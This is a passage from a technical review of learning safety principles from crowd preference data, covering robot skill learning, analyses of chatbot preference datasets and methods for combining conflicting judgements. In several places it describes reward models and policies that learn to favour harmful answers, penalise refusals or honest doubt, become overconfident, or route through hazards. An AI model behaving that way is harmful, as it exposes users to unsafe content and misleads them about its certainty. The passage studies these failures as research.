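| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The first row makes reward combination look worse than it should, because it includes weights that a careful developer would avoid. With a weight of 0.1, for example, the policy follows the task reward almost exclusively. The average is better read as a measure of how much can go wrong if the developer chooses a bad weight. In HalfCheetah, the policies with equal weights had 89% fewer violations than the task-only policy, but averaged over all ten weights, the policies had 17% more.

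A developer could avoid bad weights by testing each one and counting the violations, but only if the penalty is known, as it was here. For real applications, Lin and Brown suggest asking people to compare more examples of the finished behaviour. Their own method has the same difficulty, but its results depend less on a single setting. The weight that keeps the robot close to familiar skills had little effect on task reward over a wide range, and higher values generally made the robot safer.

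When one group was dominant, even the best weights for combining rewards gave worse results than before. A low weight led to many violations. A weight of 0.9 kept the robot safe on every task, but the robot earned a high reward only on tasks that resembled the dominant group's goal. This is the majority bias expected from the Borda count. In Swimmer, the average reward fell from 1.29 to 0.61.

The method largely avoids this bias because it keeps the groups' goals in separate skills. The reward and cost of both versions changed by about 0.02 or less on average. Safe-CPL got worse in HalfCheetah, where its cost rose from 0.03 to 0.14, but the increase varied so much between runs that a single bad run may explain it.

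The minority groups were small relative to the others, but each still supplied 1,000 sets, or 16,000 comparisons, which is plenty for learning a simple goal such as a direction. The method handled unequal shares of the data in this test, but the test didn't include a minority that supplied only a few dozen labels.

### Fewer, noisier and more scattered labels

Lin and Brown also had the program flip some of the labels at random. This increased safety violations but hardly changed the task reward.

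The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why. Suppose raters' choices follow the formula and one label in ten is flipped. A clip with a 10-point penalty would normally lose almost every comparison with an otherwise equal clip, but with the flips it wins about 10% of them. The best-fitting gap between the two clips shrinks from 10 points to 2.2. A 1-point difference in how well two clips serve a goal shrinks much less, to about 0.8 points, because raters already chose the worse clip fairly often. The hazard therefore goes from counting ten times as much as the goal difference to less than three times as much. The fitted scores still direct the robot to its goal, but they give it less reason to detour around the hazard.

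Random flips are a mild error because they have no consistent bias, so more labels can average them out. If many raters overlooked the same danger, more labels from the same people would not correct the error.

Having fewer sets of labels also reduced safety more than task success. So did having smaller sets, even when the total number of labels stayed the same, because a small set may contain only unsafe clips. If half of all clips are unsafe, this happens in a quarter of sets with one pair, 6% with two pairs and 0.4% with four. A few labels per person would then solve most of the problem. But if nine in ten clips are unsafe, 43% of sets with four pairs contain only unsafe clips.

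In the main experiments, all kinds of rater judged the same pairs of clips. A developer working with real people might well show each person different pairs. Lin and Brown tested this too, with the same total number of labels, and concluded that it made no significant difference apart from a slight loss of safety for Safe-CPL. "Slight" understates the loss, since Safe-CPL's average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.10, and from 0.06 to 0.25 in Reach. Safe-VPL's average cost rose only from 0.02 to 0.03.

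Safe-VPL has a different weakness, its reliance on additional recordings. When Lin and Brown restricted it to the labelled clips, as Safe-CPL is, its average reward fell from 0.94 to 0.88 and its cost doubled from 0.02 to 0.04. Safe-CPL looks like the better choice when there are few recordings, and Safe-VPL when raters judge different clips.

Adding more kinds of rater, with goals spaced evenly between the original ones, made performance only modestly worse. All the added raters obeyed the same safety rule, so this didn't test more varied views about safety. Lin and Brown argue that the number of distinct goals should matter more than the number of people, because the latent variable represents a rater's goal and many raters share the same one.

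Training the skills for less time slightly reduced the task reward but left safety fairly stable. This is encouraging because the proven upper limit on accidents rises with every shortfall in a skill. In practice, the undertrained skills seem to have already learned to avoid the hazards and to have fallen short mainly in pursuing their goals.

### Choosing between answers about pets

Lin and Brown also ran a small language test, which they call preliminary. It uses a single request, to talk about one kind of pet, and the answers are about birds, dogs or cats. A harmful answer is an ordinary one followed by a toxic or offensive statement, such as encouragement to abuse animals. The system only chooses between two finished answers.

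Two simulated users labeled 5,000 pairs of answers. The first provided 80% of the data and ranks the three types, A, B and C, in that order. The second provided the other 20% and ranks them in reverse. Both always prefer a safe answer to a harmful one. The new tasks use two rankings that neither user holds, B-A-C and C-A-B, and their reward ignores harm.

The method solves such a task by switching between the two users' tastes. To produce the ranking B, A, C, it has to follow the second user when choosing between A and B, and the first user for the other two pairs. Neither user ever prefers a harmful answer, so the method can switch freely without choosing a harmful one.

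| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Reward combination, weight 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Lin and Brown's method | 0.75 | 0.00 |

A reward of 0.75 is the most that a completely safe policy can earn. Half of the test pairs contain a harmful answer. If that answer is equally likely to be of either type, the task reward favours it in half of these pairs, or a quarter of all pairs, and a safe policy has to give up the reward on that quarter. A policy that followed the task reward perfectly would earn 1.00 and choose a harmful answer 25% of the time, which is close to what the task-only policy did.

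Reward combination with a weight of 0.25 was almost as harmful as the task-only policy. With a weight of 0.75, it was safe but let the first user's ranking override the new task, and it earned much less than the method. For comparison, a policy that avoided all harm and otherwise always followed the first user would earn 0.50 on average over the two tasks.

The test suits the method unusually well. The two users rank the three types of safe answer in exactly opposite orders, so for any pair, one user prefers the answer that the new task requires, and the method can learn any new ranking. If both users had preferred A to B, the method would have learned to treat that preference like the rule against harm, and it could not have solved a task that ranks B above A. Real chatbot users share many such preferences, and their requests vary far more than the test's single question about pets.

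## Does the preference data behind language models contain shared safety principles?

Real preference data for chatbots contain safety principles, but these vary with who was asked and how. Raters who are asked about harm reject answers that help with violent or illegal requests. People who vote on answers to their own requests on a public website tend to vote against refusals. In nearly every dataset, people prefer direct, relevant and well-formatted answers, which has little to do with safety. Researchers can recover some of these principles from the choices alone, but people's reasons are clearer when they also write them down.

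### Turning choices into written rules

In a training method called Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, its "constitution". Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start from people's choices and look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce them:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n.$$

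Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices the language model $M$ makes when it follows the constitution $c$, which has at most $n$ principles. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the original choices and the model's choices match.

The software shows a language model a pair of answers and the rater's choice, and asks for rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. Doing this for every pair produces many near-duplicates, so the software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group at random. A language model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, voting for one of the two answers or marking the rule as irrelevant. The software compares these votes with the raters' choices and drops rules that don't help. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top $n$ become the constitution.

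By default, the software also drops any rule that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. This avoids overly specific rules, but it could remove principles that matter for safety. If 5% of the requests in a dataset were dangerous and every rater rejected the harmful answers, a rule against such answers would match all of their choices, but the software would still drop it.

Language models already predict ordinary preferences well without a constitution, so Findeis and colleagues also tested labels that contradict those preferences. They reversed every choice in a sample from AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels by default, but with 66% when it followed a constitution that the software had extracted from 65 other reversed pairs. The rules therefore carry information from the labels, though they don't explain about a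 third of the labels.

Most of the principles in their larger search concern style. The team generated 400 candidate rules from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website where people enter a request and vote between two chatbots' answers. They selected rules that suggested a bias and tested them on about 13,000 choices. The table shows how often three of the rules matched people's choices, among the pairs to which each rule applied.

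| Rule: choose the answer that ... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| uses a numbered list | 73% | 62% | 72% |
| puts neutrality before information | 50% | 41% | 58% |

Numbered lists did well in all three datasets. Neutrality, the closest of these rules to a safety principle, did better than chance in PRISM and worse than chance in Chatbot Arena. (In AlpacaEval, it applied to only about 14 pairs.)

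Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well and that the raters may not have used any of the extracted rules. For example, if refusals are always shorter than other answers, "prefer long answers" and "prefer answers that comply" make the same predictions. Splitting a reward into a shared and a personal part raises a similar problem.

### Finding the features that predict a choice

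In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for ways the two answers in a pair differ before considering which one people chose. Their software turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair.

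The features have no names at this stage. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which it is strong and describes how the two answers differ, for example in their use of emojis. Another language model applies this description to 300 more pairs. The software discards the feature unless these judgements correlate with the feature's actual values.

The last step estimates how each feature affects people's choices:

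$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta\big).$$

The value $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ answer A has than answer B, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in length. The function $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and the software fits $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ to the labels. Including length keeps a dislike of short answers from being mistaken for a dislike of refusals.

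A dataset can reveal a preference for safety only if the answers being compared differ in safety. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and often differ in whether the chatbot engages with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with diverse values. These differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel, and none of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment concerns refusing a harmful request.

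Guessing scores 0.5 on the accuracy measure, and perfect prediction scores 1. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.67 and an ordinary reward model averaged 0.77, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The features did worst on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where they scored 0.59 and the reward model scored 0.79. HH-RLHF is also the only one of the five datasets whose raters judged harmlessness explicitly, so the method may well miss some safety principles.

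Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, which gave the team an independent check. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, using the ten strongest features from each method in each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the dislike of refusals in LMArena. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. When the team tested both sets of features together there, eight of the ten from Inverse Constitutional AI remained significant, compared with four of their own. So rules proposed by a language model may still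 be useful for finding safety principles.

### Votes against refusals

Under both methods, people's preferences differ between datasets, most of all on refusals. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes when it has a given feature, in percentage points and after accounting for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
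| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |

Raters in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF preferred refusals, while the labels in LMArena and Tulu 3 (a mixture of data for training open language models) favoured compliance. In LMArena, refusing affected preference more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues inspected the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the other answer often contained unsafe content. They also cite an earlier analysis by Zeng and colleagues that found many votes for unsafe answers in the same data.

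The four printed examples are all requests for fiction with sexual, crude or gruesome content, not for instructions that would help someone cause harm. The evidence about sexual content is mixed. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions lost 14 points, but a separate feature for producing explicit content instead of refusing had almost no effect (+1). Voters clearly disliked refusals, but their votes are weaker evidence that they liked harmful content.

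How each dataset was collected probably explains much of the contrast. In LMArena, the person who asks for an explicit story also judges the answers, so the votes on such requests come from people who wanted the content, not from the rest of the crowd. In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, raters were instructed to prefer answers that did not go along with harmful requests, so their labels partly reflect those instructions.

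A method that reuses whatever preferences raters share could therefore apply LMArena users' dislike of refusals to new tasks as if it were a safety principle.

Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2. It got 8.9% of the benchmark's safety questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it systematically scored unsafe answers above safe ones. To correct this, they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% right, and its other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

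The effect is strikingly large for 1,000 labels, since the data came from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes. But the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers also decided that these votes were wrong and replaced them with their own judgement, so the correction didn't extract a safety principle from the crowd.

LMArena uses the same votes to rank chatbots. Reversing the 1,000 votes changed the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

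### Measuring whether a preference is shared

An average effect doesn't show whether people agree. If a feature has no effect on average, everyone may be indifferent to it, or half of the raters may love it and half may hate it. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate effect for each person, $\beta_{j,a}$. They assumed that these effects follow a bell curve:

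$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\ \tau_j^2),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the average effect of feature $j$ and $\tau_j$ is how widely people differ around it.

The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of lists, with an average of −0.37 and a spread of 0.42. Most annotators preferred lists, but the team estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. Direct, practical suggestions had an average of 0.39 and a spread of 0.22. Under the bell curve, about 96% of annotators would favor them, so this preference is nearly universal.

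This is the right kind of measurement for finding shared safety principles, but these datasets don't allow it. Community Alignment is the only one of the seven with enough labels per annotator, and the answers it compares hardly differ in safety. A suitable dataset would need many labels from each person on pairs of answers where one is harmful.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Without knowing who made each choice, a developer can still detect that the labels conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2023, called distributional preference learning. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, whereas theirs predicts a range of scores that reflects how people with different hidden contexts might judge the answer. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the chance that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

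$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

Suppose an informative but harmful answer has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, because some labels reward the information and others penalise the harm. A polite refusal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, and the formula gives it a 63% chance of winning. A cautious scorer instead compares scores near the bottom of each range. At the 1st percentile, the harmful answer scores about −4.0 and the refusal about 0.8, so the refusal wins.

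The team tested this on HH-RLHF without telling the model which labels were for helpfulness and which for harmlessness. They measured the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves and not from hidden context:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}.$$

With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The drop correctly indicates that the combined data mix two objectives. But a developer would need comparable data to interpret a single value, because the categorical version also gave 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.41 for both together.

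Siththaranjan and colleagues then collected pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to requests designed to elicit harmful content. They counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often the model's scores matched people's judgments about which answers to harmless requests were more helpful.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, used the same measures for a method that learns a set of reward functions. The method looks for Pareto-optimal functions, meaning that no other candidate can match more of the labels without getting some others wrong. It starts with many random candidates and shuffles the labels. At each label in turn, it drops the candidates that predict the wrong choice, unless that would leave none. It repeats this with new shuffles, makes small random changes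 to the survivors and starts again. Some shuffles put harmlessness labels first and others put helpfulness labels first, so the final set can include functions that serve each objective.

| Method | Labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary reward model | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
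| Bell curve, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Pareto-optimal set, average score | Both | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Pareto-optimal set, cautious score | Both | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Predicting a range helped only when the scoring was cautious. With average scores, both versions of distributional preference learning favoured harmful answers more often than the ordinary reward model did. The Pareto-optimal set did better than the ordinary model even with average scores, and caution improved it only slightly. These figures don't show whether it is better or worse than cautious categorical scoring. All the percentages in the harm column are consistent with a test of 187 pairs, and if that was the test's size, the difference between 13.4%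 and 15.0% is three pairs. The two methods also define caution differently, since Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use the lowest 10% of scores instead of the lowest 1%.

The Pareto-optimal method has a clearer advantage for robots, because each reward function in the set scores a whole trajectory consistently. Suppose steps A and B are each worth 1 point to the same half of the raters, and step C is worth 1 point to the other half. A trajectory with steps A and B gives one group 2 points and the other none, while one with B and C gives everybody 1 point. Distributional preference learning predicts the same range for all three steps, so its predictions don't distinguish the two trajectories, though this makes no difference for single chatbot answers.

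Cautious scoring avoids whatever is contested, for any reason, so it would also penalise an answer written in paragraphs if some raters strongly preferred lists. It worked here because the conflict in the data was mostly between helpfulness and harm. That conflict came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how the methods would handle a crowd whose members answer the same question but hold different values. Neither method matched the 3.7% of the reward model trained on harmlessness labels alone, although that model was useless for judging helpfulness.

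### Asking people for their reasons

If raters write down what they want from an answer, researchers don't have to infer it from their choices. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests. They ranked four answers to each request and explained their ranking. They also scored prepared criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

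OpenAI used a language model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

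The 80% figure is less independent than it looks. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. The participants also judged each case in isolation. Someone might approve of an erotic story, for example, without considering how allowing such stories would affect children who use the chatbot.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria from this study, about 15,000 for 986 requests. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the answer to warn him about the legal risks and avoid repeating the stereotype. They gave a negative rating to helping him within the limits of the law. If they had only chosen between two answers, their choice could not have shown whether they objected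 to the help itself or to its wording.

The criteria also reveal conflicts that a ranking would hide. For the same request, participants positively rated both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgemental tone. A condensed version of the dataset removes such conflicts by keeping up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings. But a criterion can have a high average without being shared. Ratings run from −10 to 10, so a criterion that everyone rates 5 has the same average as one that three quarters of participants rate 10 and the rest rate −10.

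Criteria that participants wrote themselves are even harder to interpret, because only their authors rated them. The scoring formula for the full dataset multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters. A criterion with an average rating of 8 therefore contributes 16 points if 16 people rated it and 8 points if only its author did. One author has half as much influence as 16 people combined, although nobody knows whether anyone else shares that author's view.

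To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, both among people from the original study and among new participants. Scores from the full and condensed versions matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. This suggests that the criteria carry over to new people and new answers. But each criterion was written for a particular request, and the test used no new requests, so it doesn't show that the criteria could guide a chatbot on an unfamiliar task, as a general safety principle should.

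### Principles that recur

The most consistent findings across these datasets concern usefulness. Movva and colleagues found that people generally prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Preferences about tone vary more. Flippant jokes helped an answer in LMArena and on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, and LMArena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone that PRISM's raters disliked.

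People opposed helping with wrongdoing in HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and the hiring example, where researchers either asked them about harm or had them judge somebody else's request. This opposition is the best candidate for a shared safety principle, but LMArena shows that people may not apply it to their own requests.

A preference for balance on controversial subjects also recurs in studies that ask about values. PRISM's raters favoured a neutral tone and disliked one-sided opinions, and OpenAI's participants supported objectivity. But PRISM's raters also penalised chatbots that declined to take any position. Chatbot Arena's voters cared less for neutrality, at least when it meant getting less information.

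People's support for honesty about uncertainty seems to depend on how researchers describe it. OpenAI's participants largely agreed with a rule that chatbots should express uncertainty. But in HH-RLHF and PRISM, responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering the question lost 14 and 10 points, respectively. People may want a chatbot to admit its doubts and still give them an answer. A reward model trained only on these choices could learn to penalize any admission of doubt. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

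## What happens when people do not share the safety judgement?

When people disagree about what is safe, a developer has to choose a rule for combining their judgements, and can't derive that rule from the preference labels. If the developer keeps only the judgements that everybody shares, fewer remain as the crowd grows, and the most tolerant person sets the limit. A majority vote ignores how strongly people object. Protecting the worst-off group takes strong objections into account, but it requires good data on small groups and gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

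### One dissenter in a large crowd

Suppose each of 100 raters independently has a 2% chance of rejecting a safety rule. The chance that they all accept it is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. With 10 raters it would be 82%, and with 1,000 it would be about one in 600 million. If a developer requires unanimity, adding raters can therefore be enough to get a rule rejected.

Lin and Brown acknowledge that a larger crowd is more likely to include people with inconsistent safety criteria, a case their experiments did not cover.

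In a single reward model, a few dissenting raters weaken the penalty for hazards. If 2% of raters always choose a hazardous clip over an otherwise equal safe one, the best-fitting reward gap between the two clips is $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, or 3.9 points. If the learned reward and the new task's reward have equal weight, a shortcut through the hazard would then raise the total reward if it gained four extra points on the new task.

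Lin and Brown's own method may be more vulnerable. If the dissenters form a recognisable group, the method may learn a separate skill for them, which is to drive through hazards. Training on the task reward would then favour that skill whenever a hazard blocks the short route, unless the term that discourages rare latent values outweighs the extra reward.

### Different tolerances for the same danger

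People may also agree on what is dangerous but accept different amounts of it. In an appendix, Lin and Brown describe each rater $z$ as wanting the policy that best serves their goal within a personal limit $\zeta_z$ on the total safety cost. What the raters share is then only

$$\sum_t c(s_t, a_t) \le \max_z \zeta_z,$$

where $c$ is the cost of each step. The shared limit is the most permissive rater's limit.

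For example, suppose the safety limit applies to the number of seconds per trip that a car spends too close to cyclists, and three raters would accept 0, 2 and 10 seconds. Their shared limit is 10 seconds. Adding a rater can raise this limit but never lower it. A fourth rater who accepts 30 seconds would raise it to 30, and one who accepts fewer than 10 would leave it at 10.

A policy that combines skills can exceed even this limit. In the earlier two-step example, switching between two skills that each have a cost of 1 can give a total cost of 2.

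Lin and Brown's argument for the shared limit is also too simple. They reason that all raters disprefer trajectories that break the most permissive limit, but a rater's preference depends on the alternative. Suppose a rater's favourite trip makes 10 points of progress at a cost of 1, for a total of 9. A trip with the same progress and a cost of 3 totals 7, so the rater would still prefer it to leaving the car parked. The limit therefore describes the behaviour a rater likes best, but in a single comparison the rater may prefer a trip that exceeds it.

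The consensus is stronger for grave dangers. Lin and Brown argue that even if penalties vary between actions, all raters still avoid the actions whose penalty is larger than any goal could justify. This fits the survey by Jiang and colleagues, in which countries agreed more about the gravest online harms than about those of middling severity.

### Weak preferences and strong objections

Suppose 80% of people gain 0.1 points from a chatbot's answer, compared with a refusal, and the other 20% lose 5 points. If everyone votes for what they prefer, the answer wins with 80% of the votes, but its average value is $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 5$, or −0.92.

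Noise in people's choices partly corrects this. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people who gain only 0.1 points choose the answer 52% of the time, while those who lose 5 points almost never do, so the answer loses with 42% of the votes. It would win again if people chose more consistently, as they would if every gap in points were more than about five times larger.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much average value this loss of information can cost. They put each person's value for each option on a scale from 0 to 1 and define a training method's distortion as

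$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average value}}{\text{average value of the learned policy}},$$

taking the worst case over all possible populations. A perfect method has a distortion of 1.

Dividing all the gaps by 5 puts the example on their scale. The majority then values the answer at 0.02 and the refusal at 0, and the minority values the answer at 0 and the refusal at 1. The answer's average value is 0.016 and the refusal's is 0.2, so choosing the answer gives a ratio of 12.5.

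The bounds depend on a number $\beta$ that measures how consistently people choose. They pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with unlimited labels. In the example, the harmful answer starts to win when $\beta$ reaches about 25.5. The formula then gives 12.8, so the example is close to the worst case.

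The table shows the bounds for three methods when $\beta$ is large. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other policy would, on average, beat in a vote. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and the last column includes this limit.

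| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\beta$, at most a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| NLHF | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

With the limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can even be unbounded if the two options in each comparison are not drawn independently.

NLHF has the best possible guarantee, but it does little to protect a minority. With only two answers, NLHF always picks the one that gets more votes, so it would also choose the harmful answer if people voted consistently. These bounds describe worst-case populations, and a typical population may lose far less.

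### What the labels need to record

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the goal is the highest average reward across types of user. It proves that no number of anonymous comparisons can reveal which option has the higher average, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not solve the problem.

Two populations can give an answer the same share of votes even when its average value to them differs. In one population, 80% of people gain 0.1 points from the answer and 20% lose 5. In the other, 20% gain 5 points and 80% lose 0.95. With Bradley–Terry noise in the votes, the answer gets 42% in both populations, but its average value is −0.92 points in the first and +0.24 in the second.

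Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps show how much people's preferences differ. If people judged the same pair twice, with fresh noise each time, about 22% of the first population and 26% of the second would choose the answer both times. The share would be 18% if everyone had the same preferences, so the excess over 18% reflects the differences between people.

Shirali and colleagues estimate how far preferences vary without repeating questions. They train a model on pairs of labels from the same person, then use the estimate it gives to correct DPO. In a small simulation, the correction brought the policy closer to the one with the highest average reward, though not all the way. Lin and Brown's sets of 16 labels from one person also contain such pairs.

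With still richer data, one can learn the best policy exactly. Suppose a panel with one rater of every type judges each pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the panels that happen to agree reveal the average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that all raters choose the answer, compared with all choosing the refusal, are

$$\prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

where $\Delta_u$ is what type $u$ gains from the answer. Take a panel of five in which four gain 0.1 points and one loses 5. The gains sum to −4.6, so about 99% of the unanimous panels choose the refusal. Dividing −4.6 by five gives the average, −0.92.

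However, only about 5% of such panels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that leads to the best policy must discard every panel that is not unanimous. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type and average them, which uses all the labels but takes more computation.

A test of the unanimous-panel method used pairs of chatbot answers and three simulated types of voter, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The resulting reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary reward learning. But for every pair, the program drew new votes until the panel agreed, so it never had to discard one. The test shows that unanimous labels are informative but doesn't account for the effort of collecting them.

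### Serving the worst-off group

Even a correctly measured average lets small gains for many people outweigh a serious loss for a few. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the policy to improve results for whichever group it serves worst.

They first prove that a single reward model must fit some groups badly. The distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of group $u$'s own model is at least

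$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the labels, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features. The minimum distance is almost twice as large for a group with 10% of the labels as for an equally distinctive group with half of them. Chakraborty and colleagues call a related result, about the trained policy, an impossibility theorem. Using several reward models doesn't remove the conflict, because one policy cannot be ideal for two groups that want different things. A gain for one group may come at the other's expense.

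Their method sorts raters into groups by their preferences and fits a reward model $r_u$ to each group. It then looks for the policy

$$\arg\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big],$$

with the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. In the 80/20 example, the worst-off group loses 5 points if the chatbot gives the answer and nothing if it refuses, so the policy refuses.

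The method protects people from dissatisfaction, which is not the same as danger. Suppose 60% of people lose 5 points when a chatbot gives a harmful answer, and the other 40% wanted the answer and lose 6 points when it refuses. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy that minimizes the worst-off group's loss gives the harmful answer about 55% of the time, because both groups then lose the same amount on average. This problem could arise among people like LMArena's voters, who strongly disliked refusals.

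Another difficulty is that MaxMin-RLHF can serve small minorities poorly, though it is meant to protect them. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the original paper's film-review experiment, a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the method served it roughly as well as the majority. They were promoting a rival method, but this weakness is to be expected when each group's reward model is fitted only to that group's data.

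Shirali and colleagues raise the deeper objection that adding a constant to all of one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off without changing that group's labels.

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's score | 4 | 2 |
| Group B's score | 1 | 2 |
| Group B's score plus 10 | 11 | 12 |

With the original scores, X's lowest score is 1 and Y's is 2, so the worst-off rule picks Y. After the shift, X's lowest score is 4 and Y's is 2, so the rule picks X. X has the higher average both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only averages and similar weighted sums avoid this problem.

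If raters also mark answers as safe or unsafe, as they did for Safe RLHF, each group's boundary between the two could serve as that group's missing zero point. But this would require separate safety labels, which Lin and Brown want to avoid.

### Careless raters and sincere dissenters

In Lin and Brown's tests, randomly flipped labels harmed safety more than task success, so a developer has good reason to give careless raters less influence. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates raters' reliability without using any known correct answers.

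The method relies on the fact that accurate raters tend to agree with one another. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time and make independent mistakes. The two accurate raters' votes are correlated, while the third rater's guesses are correlated with nobody's. From the table of correlations, the software calculates a weight for each rater, in this case roughly in the ratio 8 to 6 to 0. The crowd's label for a pair is then

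$$\hat y_k = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i \hat v_i\, f_i(x_k)\Big),$$

where $f_i(x_k)$ is +1 or −1 depending on which clip rater $i$ chose from pair $k$, and $\hat v_i$ is the rater's weight. In this example a simple majority would be right 85% of the time, and the weighted vote 90%.

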